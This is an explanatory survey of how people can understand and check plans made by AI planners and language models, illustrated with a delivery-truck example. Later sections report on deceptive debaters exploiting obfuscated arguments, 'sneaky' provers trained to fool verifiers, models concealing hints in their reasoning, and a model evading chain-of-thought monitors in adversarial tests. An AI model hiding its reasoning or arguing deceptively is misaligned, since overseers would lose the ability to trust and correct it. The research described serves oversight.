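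The method assumes that the person's picture of the task is a state abstraction of the rover's, meaning the same picture with certain facts missing. The possible pictures form a lattice, a network in which each link adds or removes one fact. The program rules out any picture in which the person's suggestion would fail, because she wouldn't have made the suggestion if she had seen the task that way. It then examines only the simplest pictures that remain. An explanation that refutes her suggestion in those also refutes it in any more detailed picture, since adding true facts can add obstacles but never remove them. The explanation therefore works for her even though the program never identifies which picture is hers.

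This can also help the dispatcher who knew the spoiling limit but hadn't applied it. Model reconciliation gave him no explanation. This method would infer from his suggestion that he didn't know the limit, and would therefore include it in the explanation. The inference would be wrong, but the explanation would remind him of the fact he failed to use. The reminder may not be enough, because he may still not add up the minutes.

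If the person suggests several plans, the program must find the set of facts that refutes them all while changing the person's picture of the problem as little as possible. Deciding whether a set of a given size exists is NP-complete, so no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case. This is hard because one fact may refute several plans, and different facts may refute the same plan. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore also use a greedy algorithm, which repeatedly picks the fact that changes the person's picture least per newly refuted plan.

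Suppose a dispatcher suggests six rounds. The spoiling limit rules out rounds 1, 2, 4 and 5, the bridge's weight limit rules out 1, 2 and 3, and the grocer's opening hours rule out 4, 5 and 6. If all three facts take the same effort to explain, the greedy algorithm starts with the spoiling limit, because it rules out the most rounds. The algorithm then has to add both other facts to rule out rounds 3 and 6. But the weight limit and the opening hours together rule out all six rounds, so the spoiling limit was unnecessary.

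According to the paper, the greedy explanation never uses more than ln k times as many facts as the smallest one, where k is the largest number of plans that a single fact refutes. This can't be quite right, because in the example k is 4 and ln 4 is about 1.39, but the greedy explanation uses three facts when two are enough, a ratio of 1.5. The standard bound for this algorithm is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, which is about 2.08 when k is 4.

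In tests on five standard domains, the greedy algorithm usually came much closer than that. For satellite problems with four suggested plans, its explanations were about 1.4% worse than the best ones and took 68% less time to find. When there was only one suggested plan, a single missing fact (or a family of similar facts) was always enough to refute it. But the researchers generated the suggested plans by computer from versions of the problem with facts removed at random, and people may leave out facts less randomly.

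The guarantee also disappears when the person's suggestion would work but is worse than the plan. Suppose she suggests a round that looks ten minutes shorter than the planner's, but she has overlooked six minutes of roadworks and a six-minute queue. Neither delay alone makes her round longer than the planner's, but together they make it two minutes longer. An algorithm that scores facts one by one can't detect this combined effect.

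A missing fact may also be too technical for the listener. If a robot puts away groceries, for example, "medicine goes in the medicine cabinet" is easier to understand than a rule about which grasp points its gripper can reach. The 2021 method lets a designer arrange the lattice so that the program tries the easier facts first.

The accompanying user study tested only whether less detail helps. Twenty-eight students played a version of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, in which they first had to turn on a switch. They didn't know the rules for each action. When they tried an impossible move, half saw the complete rules and state of the game, and half saw only the facts behind their recent mistakes. The group that saw less finished in 164 seconds on average, compared with 201 for the other group, and reported a lower workload (8.4 compared with 10.1), mainly because the task felt less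 mentally demanding.

The paper reports no significance tests for these differences, and with 14 people in each group they could be due to chance. The program also chose the level of detail based on the failed move instead of searching the lattice, so the study doesn't show that the method finds the right level for a particular person. Because the players had to discover the rules, the explanations mostly closed a model gap. The study didn't test people who know all the rules but make a mistake in applying them, such as a dispatcher who has miscounted the minutes.

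## Can a person ever check that no better plan exists?

A dispatcher can check that T2's 25-minute round works by going through it step by step: load, drive to the grocer, unload, drive to the butcher, unload. Programs called plan validators do the same for longer plans. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (Dold, Helmert and colleagues, 2025) describes this as routine, because the plan serves as its own proof. But to check that no other plan is faster, the dispatcher has to rule out every alternative, including those nobody has thought of.

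The organisers of the international planning competition have had this problem since 2004, when they introduced a category for planners that are supposed to find the lowest-cost plan. *Optimality Certificates for Classical Planning* (Mugdan, Christen and Eriksson, 2023) reports that the organisers put great effort into checking whether lower-cost plans existed, either by solving the tasks beforehand with special-purpose programs or by working out a minimum cost on paper. A later competition tested planners on detecting unsolvable problems. *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning* (Eriksson, Röger and Helmert, 2017) reports that its rules excluded a planner from a whole type of problem if it wrongly identified one problem of that type as unsolvable. This was meant to discourage guessing.

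### Why some true claims have no short proof

Complexity theory classifies yes-or-no questions by how much time or memory a computer needs as the questions get longer. A question is in NP if every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and in coNP if every "no" has one. It is in PSPACE if a computer can answer it with a modest amount of memory, however long that takes. "Short", "quickly" and "modest" all mean polynomial in the length of the question. PSPACE contains both NP and coNP. Most researchers believe it is larger than either, but nobody has proved it.

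Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether a planning problem has a plan is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is one of the hardest problems in PSPACE. Bäckström and Jonsson add in *Algorithms and Limits for Compact Plan Representations* (2012) that it stays this hard even if every action changes only one fact.

It follows that some true claims of the form "no plan costs less than B" almost certainly have no short proof. Suppose that they all had one:

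1. A problem with n yes-or-no facts has 2ⁿ states. A plan that visits the same state twice can skip the detour, so if there is a plan at all, there is one with fewer than 2ⁿ actions.
2. Let every action cost 1 and set B to 2ⁿ, a number with only n + 1 binary digits. "No plan costs less than B" now means that there is no plan.
3. Every unsolvable problem would therefore have a short proof that it is unsolvable.
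4. Deciding whether a problem is unsolvable is also PSPACE-complete, because a computer can answer the opposite of any question with the same memory. Every question in PSPACE would then have short proofs, and NP would equal PSPACE.

Delivery rounds don't need such long plans, since the number of actions grows roughly in line with the number of customers. The question "is there a round that takes less than B minutes?" is then in NP, because any such round is a short proof that the answer is yes. It is also as hard as any question in NP, since it includes the travelling salesman problem of finding the shortest route through a set of places. If every correct "no" had a short proof too, NP would equal coNP, which most researchers also doubt.

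Both results concern the worst case. They make it very unlikely that every planning problem has a short proof of this kind, but a particular problem may well have one.

### Proving a minimum

In the example with three trucks, a person can check that no better plan exists, because no truck can visit both shops in less than 10 + 15 = 25 minutes, and T2 takes exactly 25.

The 25 minutes are a lower bound, a figure that no plan can beat. A lower bound can be useful even if no plan reaches it. For the round with ten customers, the dispatcher could find the shortest drive to each customer from anywhere else on the round and add up the ten figures. Every round has to reach each customer, so none can take less than this total. Suppose the total is 118 minutes and the planner's round takes 132. The dispatcher can't conclude that the round is optimal, but he knows that no other round would save more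 than 14 minutes, which may be enough if the truck is waiting. To find this out, he had to compare 100 drives instead of 3,628,800 orders.

Planners obtain lower bounds on cost from abstractions, which are simplified versions of a problem that never raise its minimum cost. Dold and colleagues use the example of a pattern database, a common method. The planner keeps a few chosen facts, deletes the others, and calculates the lowest cost of reaching the goal from every state of the smaller problem. It stores these costs in a table, where it can look up a lower bound for any state of the real problem.

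If the planner keeps only the truck's position and the deliveries it has made, the table gives 25 minutes from the depot. That is exact for T2 but too low for T1, because the table leaves out the spoiling limit. Keeping more facts can raise the bound but also makes the table larger.

### Plans too long to read

Even checking that a plan works is easy only if the plan is fairly short. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player has to move a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. For 20 discs, that is 1,048,575 moves, which would take about twelve days at one move per second.

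Yet the plan has a very short description. To move 20 discs, move the top 19 to the spare peg, move the largest disc, and then move the 19 onto it. The same instructions apply to the 19 discs, then to 18, and so on.

The description also shows why no solution is shorter. The largest disc has to move at least once, and it can only do so when the other 19 are together on one peg. Every solution therefore has to move the 19 discs out of the way and back again. If T(n) is the smallest number of moves for n discs, then

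T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1

Someone who follows this argument can be certain that the plan is optimal after reading almost none of it.

Bäckström and Jonsson asked whether long plans always have short descriptions, for example using macros, which are named sequences of actions that can contain other macros. They found that most long plans don't. In one of their problems, a planner must count to 2ⁿ − 1 in steps of one, choosing between two actions at each step. With n = 10, there are 2¹⁰²³ different plans, each 1,023 steps long. Identifying one of them takes 1,023 bits, one for each step, so usually no description is shorter than the list of choices.

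The planner may not always be able to pick a plan that is easy to describe, such as always choosing the first action, because some problems don't seem to have one. Bäckström and Jonsson construct a problem in which every plan has to work through all logic puzzles of a certain size. At a known position for each puzzle, the plan contains one action if the puzzle has a solution and a different action if it doesn't. If the plan had a short description that let a computer look up any step quickly, the computer could use it to solve the puzzles faster than researchers believe is possible. A computer can quickly look up a step in a plan made of macros, so macros can't always shorten a plan enough either.

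A short description also has to be checkable, or the person can't tell whether it describes a plan that works. If every solvable problem had a plan with a short description that was quick to check, NP would again equal PSPACE.

To explain long plans, Bäckström and Jonsson suggest grouping actions by purpose. One of their plans alternates between actions that increase a counter and actions that test part of a puzzle. An engineer would understand it much better as a loop with two steps. Similarly, "for each customer, drive there and unload" is easier to read than 20 separate actions. They leave open how a program could find such groups.

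### Proofs for a program to check

A program may be able to check a proof that is too long or too technical for a person. A certificate is a proof that a program can check without repeating the planner's search. To certify that a problem is unsolvable, Eriksson and colleagues use a set of states that contains the starting state but no goal state, and no action leads out of the set. Any plan therefore stays inside the set and can't reach the goal.

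For T3, this set could consist of three kinds of state: the meat is at the depot, the meat is at the grocer after at least ten minutes without refrigeration, or the meat has spoiled. T3 can't use the bridge, so it can only take the meat from the depot to the grocer. From there, it can return to the depot or drive on to the butcher, where it arrives after at least 25 minutes with spoiled meat. Spoiled meat stays spoiled, so no action leads out of the set.

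Dold and colleagues use the same idea for lower bounds, but they include the cost so far. The following table would certify that no round takes less than 25 minutes:

| Situation | Driving time so far |
|---|---|
| No shop visited | at least 0 min |
| One shop visited, truck at that shop | at least 10 min |
| One shop visited, truck back at the depot | at least 20 min |
| Both shops visited | at least 25 min |

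A checker has to confirm three things. First, the table is correct at the start, when no time has passed. Second, it stays correct after every possible drive. For example, a truck at its first shop has driven for at least 10 minutes, so going to the other shop brings its total to at least 25 minutes, and returning to the depot brings it to at least 20. Third, the goal requires both visits, so no plan reaches it in less than 25 minutes. The checker looks only at single drives, but the table covers every possible round, including those that return to the depot five times.

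Every unsolvable problem has a certificate of the kind Eriksson and colleagues describe, because the set of all reachable states always meets the three conditions. If the certificate is in a suitable format, it can be checked in time polynomial in the lengths of the certificate and the problem. Bylander's result therefore implies that some problems have only very long certificates, unless NP equals PSPACE. Planners try to keep certificates short by writing the set as a logical formula instead of listing its states.

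The method of proof can also make a certificate much longer than necessary. Mugdan and colleagues give the example of a room with n lights, each with its own switch. Turning them all on takes n presses, because each press turns on only one light. One of their two methods adds a cost limit to the problem and has a planner prove that the new problem is unsolvable. For 20 lights and a limit of 19 presses, a planner that solved the original problem in 20 steps may have to examine 1,048,555 combinations of lights.

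Their other method records the planner's own reasoning about costs, and it did better in tests on standard planning problems. A planner that didn't estimate the remaining cost produced certificates for 88% of the problems it could solve, and a separate program verified 98% of these certificates, with up to four hours for each. For a planner that used estimates, the figures were 82% and 86%, because each state it ruled out by an estimate needed its own small proof. The other attempts ran out of time or memory, and the program found no incorrect certificates.

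Producing a certificate took about ten times as long as planning alone. Mugdan and colleagues charted certificate sizes on a scale that goes up to 100,000 mebibytes, and one mebibyte holds about as much text as a long novel.

Dold and colleagues' method should need less computation, at least in theory. They show that for A*, a common search method, writing the certificate takes at most a constant multiple of the planning time, as long as the same is true of justifying the cost estimates. This holds for pattern databases, but for the other kind of estimate they examine, the extra work can also grow with the number of facts in the problem. The planner records its reasoning as it searches, leaves blanks for the final cost, and fills them in once it has found a plan. Dold and colleagues give proofs rather than experiments, and they only conjecture that the method will work for most other planners.

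The planner writes this proof as a series of inequalities, which an existing program called VeriPB can check. A proof's length can depend greatly on the language it is written in. For example, it is easy to see that 11 parcels don't fit into 10 lockers that hold one parcel each. *LeanCSP* (2026) compares two proof languages on this puzzle and another like it. With inequalities, the number of steps hardly grew as the puzzles got larger. In a language that only allows statements joined by "or", the number grew exponentially, and the program ran out of time on puzzles of moderate size.

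### What the checker doesn't check

Chakraborti and colleagues' survey describes certificates as useful for developers but too complicated for end users. People therefore leave the checking to a program. This is safer than trusting the planner, because a checker is much simpler and can be used with many planners.

Researchers can also prove that the checker works correctly. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) does this for problems in which actions take time, as T1's drive over the bridge does while the meat is getting warm. According to the paper, earlier formal proofs took about 3,000 lines for a validator of ordinary plans and about 17,500 lines for a planner.

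Language models now write some of these proofs. In *Formalization of Lower-Bound Certificates for Optimal Classical Planning*, three models, including Claude Fable 5, wrote a formal proof based on Dold and colleagues' argument that their certificates are reliable. Isabelle, a program for checking mathematical proofs, can verify each step, so nobody has to trust the models' reasoning. But a person still has to check that the formal definitions mean the same as those in the original paper.

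A similar gap can exist between a planning problem and the version that a program works with. *The Refutation Gap* (2026) describes one in a method for finding the smallest circuit for a task. To save time, the method skips some circuits as redundant, but the certificate doesn't prove that skipping them is justified. Mugdan and colleagues' first method has the same weakness, because nothing checks the step that adds the cost limit. And if someone has entered a wrong driving time for the road to the grocer, even a flawless certificate will prove only that T2's round is the fastest on the incorrect map.

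The dispatcher also learns little from a message that the checker has accepted the certificate. He knows that T2's round is optimal but not why, so he can't tell whether it would still be optimal if the grocer moved.

### Asking questions instead of reading a proof

Sometimes a person can verify a claim by questioning whoever makes it. Suppose the butcher says two cuts of meat are different, but they look the same to the dispatcher. The dispatcher secretly tosses a coin to decide which cut to hold up, asks the butcher to name it, and repeats this 20 times. If the cuts were identical, the butcher would have to guess, and he would get all 20 right only about once in a million attempts. So if he gets them all right, the dispatcher can be almost certain that the cuts differ, even though he still can't see any difference.

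In an interactive proof, a checker tests a claim by asking random questions of a prover. Building on work by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, Shamir proved in *IP = PSPACE* (1992) that a checker with little computing power can verify any true claim in PSPACE this way, including the claim that no better plan exists, if the prover has unlimited computing power. The checker could still accept a false claim, but repeating the test can make the chance of this as small as the checker wants.

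This is compatible with the lack of short written proofs. The answers are convincing only because the prover couldn't know the questions in advance, so a record of the conversation wouldn't convince anyone else.

Shamir's method turns the claim into a series of equations between polynomials and tests them at random values. Two different polynomials have the same value at only a few points, so a false equation will almost certainly fail the test. A person using this method would have to do a lot of arithmetic with large numbers, and the arithmetic would not help them understand anything about the trucks.

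### Debate between two AIs

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a form of interaction that people could follow more easily, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human judge decides who is right. If the judge can check only short arguments, a single AI can convince her of true answers to questions in NP by showing her a proof. With two AIs that both argue perfectly, she could in theory get the right answer to any question in PSPACE.

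Suppose one AI claims that 1,000,000 moves are enough to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, and the other says that this is impossible. They could settle it like this:

1. The first AI describes where the discs are after 500,000 moves.
2. If the whole solution is impossible, at least one half must be impossible too. The second AI picks that half.
3. The first AI describes the position in the middle of that half, the second AI picks again, and so on.
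4. After 20 rounds, only one move is left, and the judge checks whether the rules allow it.

The judge has checked only one move, but if both AIs played perfectly, she can tell from the result whether any solution of up to a million moves exists.

Irving and colleagues tested debate on pictures of handwritten digits. Two programs argued about which digit a picture showed by revealing pixels to a third program, the judge. With six random pixels, the judge was right 59.4% of the time. When the debating programs chose the six pixels, its accuracy rose to 88.9%.

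The Tower of Hanoi debate works only if the second AI can tell which half is impossible. *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes how a dishonest debater can exploit this. Suppose the debater claims that a 140-minute round is the best for the ten customers. It divides all the other rounds into 1,000 groups and gives a plausible reason why each group contains nothing better. One of the reasons is wrong, but neither AI knows which.

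The honest AI may have good grounds for distrusting the argument as a whole, but it can't find the error. If it challenges a reason at random, the judge will find that reason correct 999 times out of 1,000. It could tell the judge that there must be an error somewhere, but a dishonest AI could make the same objection to a sound argument.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) changes the rules so that the honest AI doesn't need to find the error. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each smaller claim is true. The prover then has to pick one of these claims and argue that its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there.

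In the example, the estimator could give each of the 1,000 reasons a 99.9% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 1,000 reasons are right is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The prover can't locate the error either, so it can't show that any particular estimate is wrong.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest debater can win under these rules with about as much computing power as its opponent. But their proof assumes the argument is stable, meaning that slightly different probabilities for its parts wouldn't change the conclusion. A proof that no better plan exists will often be unstable, since a single error among 1,000 groups can make it worthless. Even if all 1,000 reasons were correct, a doubt of 0.1% about each would reduce confidence in the proof to 37%. The proof that no truck can do the round in less than 25 minutes is safer because it has only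 two steps.

### What happened with real judges

Most experiments on debate have tested judges who lacked information. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges answered questions about long stories they hadn't read. The judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate between two people who knew the story, compared with 74% with a single adviser, who might be arguing for the wrong answer.

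*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Akbir Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models as debaters in a similar task. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. Language models acting as judges were right 76% of the time with help and 48% without.

In both studies, debaters could support their answers with quotations from the story. The quotations close a model gap by giving the judge facts she didn't have. A dispatcher who already knows every driving time can't benefit from debate in this way.

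*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) includes questions closer to the dispatcher's situation. Weaker language models judged debates between stronger ones, and for some questions about mathematics, programming and logic, the judges had all the information that the debaters had. Judges did better with debate than with a single adviser who was equally likely to argue for the right or the wrong answer. But they did clearly better than judges who had no help only when they couldn't see the text that the question was about. When they had all the information and needed help only with the reasoning, the results were mixed.

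## What changes when the AI is a learned system with no readable model?

Every explanation of T1's round so far has relied on a planning problem that somebody wrote down. Learned systems often have no such description. Suppose the depot replaces its planner with a neural network trained on millions of simulated delivery days. The network receives the current state and returns the next action. It may have learned something like the spoiling limit, but nobody could find it among the network's millions of numbers.

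The dispatcher can still get an explanation that is easy to follow, but it may be wrong about how the system works. Suppose he hears that the network sends T1 over the bridge first to keep the meat fresh. He would then expect it to send T1 to the grocer first when the butcher has ordered knives instead of meat, because that round is ten minutes shorter. But if small trucks always carried meat in the simulations, the network may have learned to send small trucks over the bridge, whatever they carry. In that case the explanation would be a good argument for the route, but it would not be faithful, because a faithful explanation must report what determined the network's choice.

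### A small model in the user's own words

Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Gap*, answer "why not?" questions about such systems by building a small readable model that covers only the question. They need a simulator that can run actions and report the results, and a list of concepts from the user, such as "the meat is fresh". Suppose T2 is in the workshop, the network sends T1 over the bridge, and the dispatcher suggests going to the grocer first. The method would work like this:

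1. For each concept, the program trains a classifier, which decides whether the concept applies in a given state. The classifier learns from examples of states where it does and states where it doesn't.
2. The program runs the dispatcher's round in the simulator until an action fails. Here, T1 fails to deliver the meat.
3. It lists the concepts that don't apply at that moment. The meat isn't fresh, the truck isn't refrigerated, and the cereals are no longer on board. Any of these could be the missing precondition.
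4. It makes random moves from states in the two rounds and looks for situations where delivering the meat works. If T1 takes only the meat over the bridge, the delivery works without refrigeration and without cereals on board, so the program crosses both off the list.
5. It tells the dispatcher that the delivery failed because the meat wasn't fresh.

If the person's suggestion works but costs more, the program looks for concepts that make its actions expensive. For an action a and concepts c₁ to cₖ, it estimates

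C_abs({c₁, …, cₖ}, a) = the lowest cost of a in any state where c₁, …, cₖ all apply

In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, for example, a character has to get past a skull to reach a key, and the system's plan costs 20. A user suggests attacking the skull instead of jumping over it. The program's output is that attacking with a skull on the left costs at least 500. This bound is based only on the states the program has sampled, so it would be false if attacking cost less than 500 in some rarer state.

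### How sure can the program be?

The program may also be left with a wrong precondition that no sample has ruled out. It therefore calculates how likely each candidate is. A true precondition applies in every state where the action works. For any other concept, Sreedharan and colleagues assume that it is as common in those states as in all the others. Let p be the initial probability that a concept is a precondition, and f the share of all states in which it applies. If the action has worked in n sampled states and the concept applied in all of them, the probability rises to

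p / (p + (1 − p)fⁿ)

This leaves out classifier errors, which the full method allows for. With p = 0.5, ten such states raise the probability to 99.9% for a concept that applies half the time, but only to 53% for one that applies 99% of the time. Similarly, in *Montezuma's Revenge*, the correct explanation for one suggestion reached only 51% because it used a very common concept. The program still chose it because it had eliminated every other candidate after about 100 samples.

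If the dispatcher's list doesn't include "the meat is fresh", the program crosses off every concept on it and reports that the vocabulary is insufficient. He can then add concepts, or another program can try to find some. This result is useful because he at least knows he hasn't been given a reason.

But the list doesn't always end up empty. Suppose T1 carried both loads in every sample. It can then deliver fresh meat only by going to the butcher first, so the cereals were still on board at every successful delivery. The program would report to the dispatcher that T1 can't deliver meat without cereals on board. If the cereals are on board in half of all states, ten successful deliveries would raise the program's confidence in this to 99.9%. The formula fails here because the cereals are on board much more often when the delivery works, even though they aren't a precondition for it.

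Sreedharan and colleagues tested the method on four suggestions in *Montezuma's Revenge* and on variants of the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The program found the correct explanation each time, so the right concept was always on the list. These tests therefore don't measure how often a missing concept leads to a false explanation.

In a user study, 19 of 20 people preferred being told which precondition was missing to being told only which action had failed. For explanations of cost, 16 of 20 preferred one that used concepts to a list of each step's cost. But they rated the explanations they preferred only 3.5 and 3.2 out of 5 for completeness.

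Another group played a version of Sokoban in which they first had to turn on a switch, a rule they had to discover. After an impossible move, 23 players read which precondition was missing, and 25 saw a saliency map, a picture that highlights what an AI playing the game would focus on. Those who read the precondition finished in 44 seconds on average, compared with 134 for the others. The map highlighted the switch but didn't show what to do with it, so the result mainly shows that people learn a rule faster when someone states it. Stating the rule closes a model gap, but none of the players had to judge an AI's plan.

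The method also explains the simulator rather than the network. Sreedharan and colleagues assume that the system makes sound decisions based on its model of the task. If the dispatcher asks "why not the grocer first?", the difference hardly matters, because the meat would spoil on that round whatever the network's reason for avoiding it. But the explanation doesn't tell him how the network will handle other cargo, such as a box of knives.

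### Reasons written after the answer

A language model can plan a round and then justify it in fluent prose. It writes the justification as it writes any other text, by continuing the conversation, and nothing guarantees that the justification matches the computation behind the plan. If the dispatcher had mentioned that he likes T2, the model might have chosen T2 because of that remark but cited refrigeration as the reason.

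The dispatcher may not need to know how the model reached its answer. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes explaining this from legibility, which lets people check whether the answer is correct. "No truck can visit both shops in under 25 minutes, and T2 takes 25" is legible because the dispatcher can check it, even if the model was only trying to agree with him. Faithfulness to the model's actual reasoning matters when he can't check the whole argument, or when he wants to know what the model will choose tomorrow.

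Researchers test for hidden influences by adding a hint about the answer to a question. If the model follows the hint, they check whether it mentions the hint. According to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues found that models revealed their use of hints in only 1% to 20% of cases. These were reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, so even text written beforehand can omit what influenced the answer.

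### Reasoning written before the answer

Written reasoning, or chain of thought, has a better claim to be faithful than a later justification. The model produces its answer with the reasoning in front of it, so the reasoning can influence the answer, though it doesn't have to. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes four tests for this, developed by Lanham and colleagues. Applied to T1's round, they would go like this:

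- Ask for the route without any reasoning. If the model gives the same route, it may not have needed the reasoning.
- Insert a mistake, such as a spoiling limit of 31 minutes instead of 21. If the model relies on its reasoning, it should now send T1 to the grocer first.
- Rephrase the reasoning without changing its meaning. The route should stay the same.
- Replace the reasoning with meaningless filler. If the route stays the same, the content of the reasoning wasn't needed.

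These results are harder to interpret than they look. A model that can work out T1's route without written reasoning may still have written down its real reasons, just as a dispatcher can write out a sum he could have done in his head. In the second test, the model may also notice the wrong spoiling limit and correct it, which would count against it.

*Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be self-consistent, uses a test closer to what the dispatcher needs. The researchers change the factor that the model called decisive in its reasoning and check whether its behaviour changes accordingly. If the model wrote that T1 must cross the bridge first because of the meat, it should choose the other route when the meat is replaced with knives. The paper suggests using the same test as a training signal, so that models learn to write reasoning that matches their behaviour.

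Measurements of faithfulness from 2025 and 2026 vary widely. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites a 2026 study by Young of 12 models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. Their faithfulness scores ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and how a model was trained predicted its score better than its size did. The paper also cites a finding that suggests one reason, which is that training that rewards only correct final answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 percentage points without lowering accuracy.

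*Lie to Me* (2026) reviews earlier work that found reasoning models substantially more faithful than other language models. But that comparison covered three reasoning models and used only one kind of hint, which suggested what the user wanted to hear. Other researchers found that reasoning was also often unfaithful when nobody had planted a hint. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) examines how much the scores also depend on the classifier that decides whether reasoning counts as faithful. A figure such as 39.7% therefore means little unless the reader knows how it was measured.

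Developers also read the reasoning to detect misbehaviour, and how well this works is called monitorability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (3 September 2026) reports that Astra is less monitorable than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. In tests that pushed it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. These findings come largely from such adversarial tests, and in OpenAI's other evaluations, Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions. OpenAI still concludes that developers need ways to audit a model besides reading its reasoning.

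Future models may write down even less of their reasoning. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra is a looped Transformer, a type of network that runs information through the same layers repeatedly, which lets it do more computation between written words. Several safety experts told the magazine that they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies following its example and taking the technique further, until people could no longer read the models' reasoning at all.

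### Training a model to be checkable

A model's written solution can be a good proof even if it doesn't faithfully record the model's reasoning, and developers can train for that. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with grade-school maths problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024). They first trained a model only to get the right answers. It became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct made nearly twice as many errors as they did with solutions from before this training.

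The researchers then trained the model, which they call the prover, against a much weaker one, the verifier. They wanted two properties. Write h(x) for the prover's solution to problem x when it tries to help, s(x) for its solution when it tries to deceive, and v for the verifier's score between 0 and 1:

- Completeness: h(x) is correct and v(x, h(x)) = 1 for every problem x.
- Soundness: whenever s(x) is wrong, v(x, s(x)) = 0, whichever deceptive prover wrote it.

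No real model meets these conditions perfectly, so the training only approximates them. In each round, the verifier learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. The prover then earns rewards for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its helpful role and wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. The next verifier also trains on these solutions, so tricks that fooled earlier verifiers stop working.

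When Kirchner and colleagues put correctness before convincingness in the reward, the two roles seemed to develop different styles, and a verifier could tell them apart without finding any errors. Training worked better when the reward penalized every solution with a below-average score, right or wrong. A verifier trained with a thousandth of the prover's computing power worked well, but with a ten-thousandth, training became unstable. A verifier as large as the prover didn't get better at resisting deception.

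To test whether people benefited, the researchers collected 15,983 judgements from 75 people, again with a 45-second limit, and excluded four people whose answers were no better than chance. People judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately as the rounds progressed. By the end, they did as well as they did with solutions the model wrote before any of this training. The model gained about half as much accuracy as it would have from training for correctness alone.

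The sneaky solutions also seemed to get harder for people to detect, which would mean that this training makes the model better at deceiving people as well as at explaining. But that result comes from a flawed pilot study, in which ten people judged the rounds in order over a month and may have become more practised or more tired.

This method needs problems with known answers, which is the main obstacle to using it for the dispatcher. A planner could supply the answers for rounds with two or three customers, but the developers would have to hope that the model's solutions stayed checkable for rounds with ten. The experiment used only one set of easy problems and doesn't show whether they would.

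Kirchner and colleagues suspected that the model lost accuracy because the same text had to both solve the problem and convince the verifier. They suggested letting one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution. Kim and Lee tried this with smaller models in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026). Their solver was right 57.0% of the time, and 56.9% of the rewritten solutions had the right answer. A single model trained by a method similar to the 2024 one reached only 22.3%, though this may be partly because it had to write its proof without reasoning first.

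Kim and Lee call a rewritten solution faithful if it ends with the solver's answer, regardless of how the solver reached it. So whenever the solver is wrong, which was 43% of the time, their rewriting model has to write an argument for a wrong answer. Readers therefore need to be able to find the error, but Kim and Lee didn't test the rewritten solutions on people.

Readers also make mistakes when they check. Interactive proofs in complexity theory assume a checker who carries out every step correctly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) allows for a person who misjudges a step and for an honest model that fails to answer a fair question, and limits the effect of each kind of error separately.

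### Letting a tool check the plan

People can avoid some of these mistakes by having a program check the plan. Lee, Porfirio and colleagues (2025), in *VeriPlan*, combined the language model GPT-4 with a model checker, a program that goes through a plan state by state and looks for broken rules:

1. The user describes the task in everyday language, and GPT-4 drafts a plan.
2. GPT-4 also extracts the user's rules and translates them into temporal logic. It then translates them back into everyday language, and the user confirms or rejects each one.
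3. The user moves a slider to set how strictly each rule applies.
4. The model checker tests the plan and lists the rules it breaks.
5. GPT-4 revises the plan, with up to three attempts in all.

In one of the tasks, a counsellor has to bring three relatives from a waiting room to a counselling room, one at a time, without leaving certain pairs alone together. The only solution involves taking one of them back to the waiting room. One participant hadn't thought of that until the system suggested a plan that included it.

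Twelve people tried the full system and three reduced versions. They rated the full system significantly higher than GPT-4 alone for performance, usefulness and satisfaction, but not for ease of use. Ratings also fell when people couldn't confirm the rules, even though the model checker was still running. Five of the 12 gave up on that version after at most two attempts because the system had misunderstood their rules. The study measured how good people thought the plans were and didn't measure whether the plans were correct.

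Confirming a rule in everyday language doesn't guarantee that the formula is right. For a dinner party on Wednesday at 6 p.m., the paper gives a formula of the form

G((Wednesday ∧ 6:00 PM) → F dinnerParty)

G means "always" and F means "now or at some later point". The formula therefore accepts a plan with the party on Thursday. A user who read "there is a dinner party on Wednesday at 6 p.m." would confirm the rule, and the checker would then approve the wrong plan. GPT-4 also translates the plan for the checker, and the user doesn't confirm that translation.

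Such a system could show the dispatcher that T1's grocer-first round breaks the rule about fresh meat, and he wouldn't have to trust the language model's account of its reasons. But it checks only the plan it is given. It would approve T1's 35-minute round even if T2 were free and could finish in 25. If all three attempts failed, he still wouldn't know whether a plan existed.

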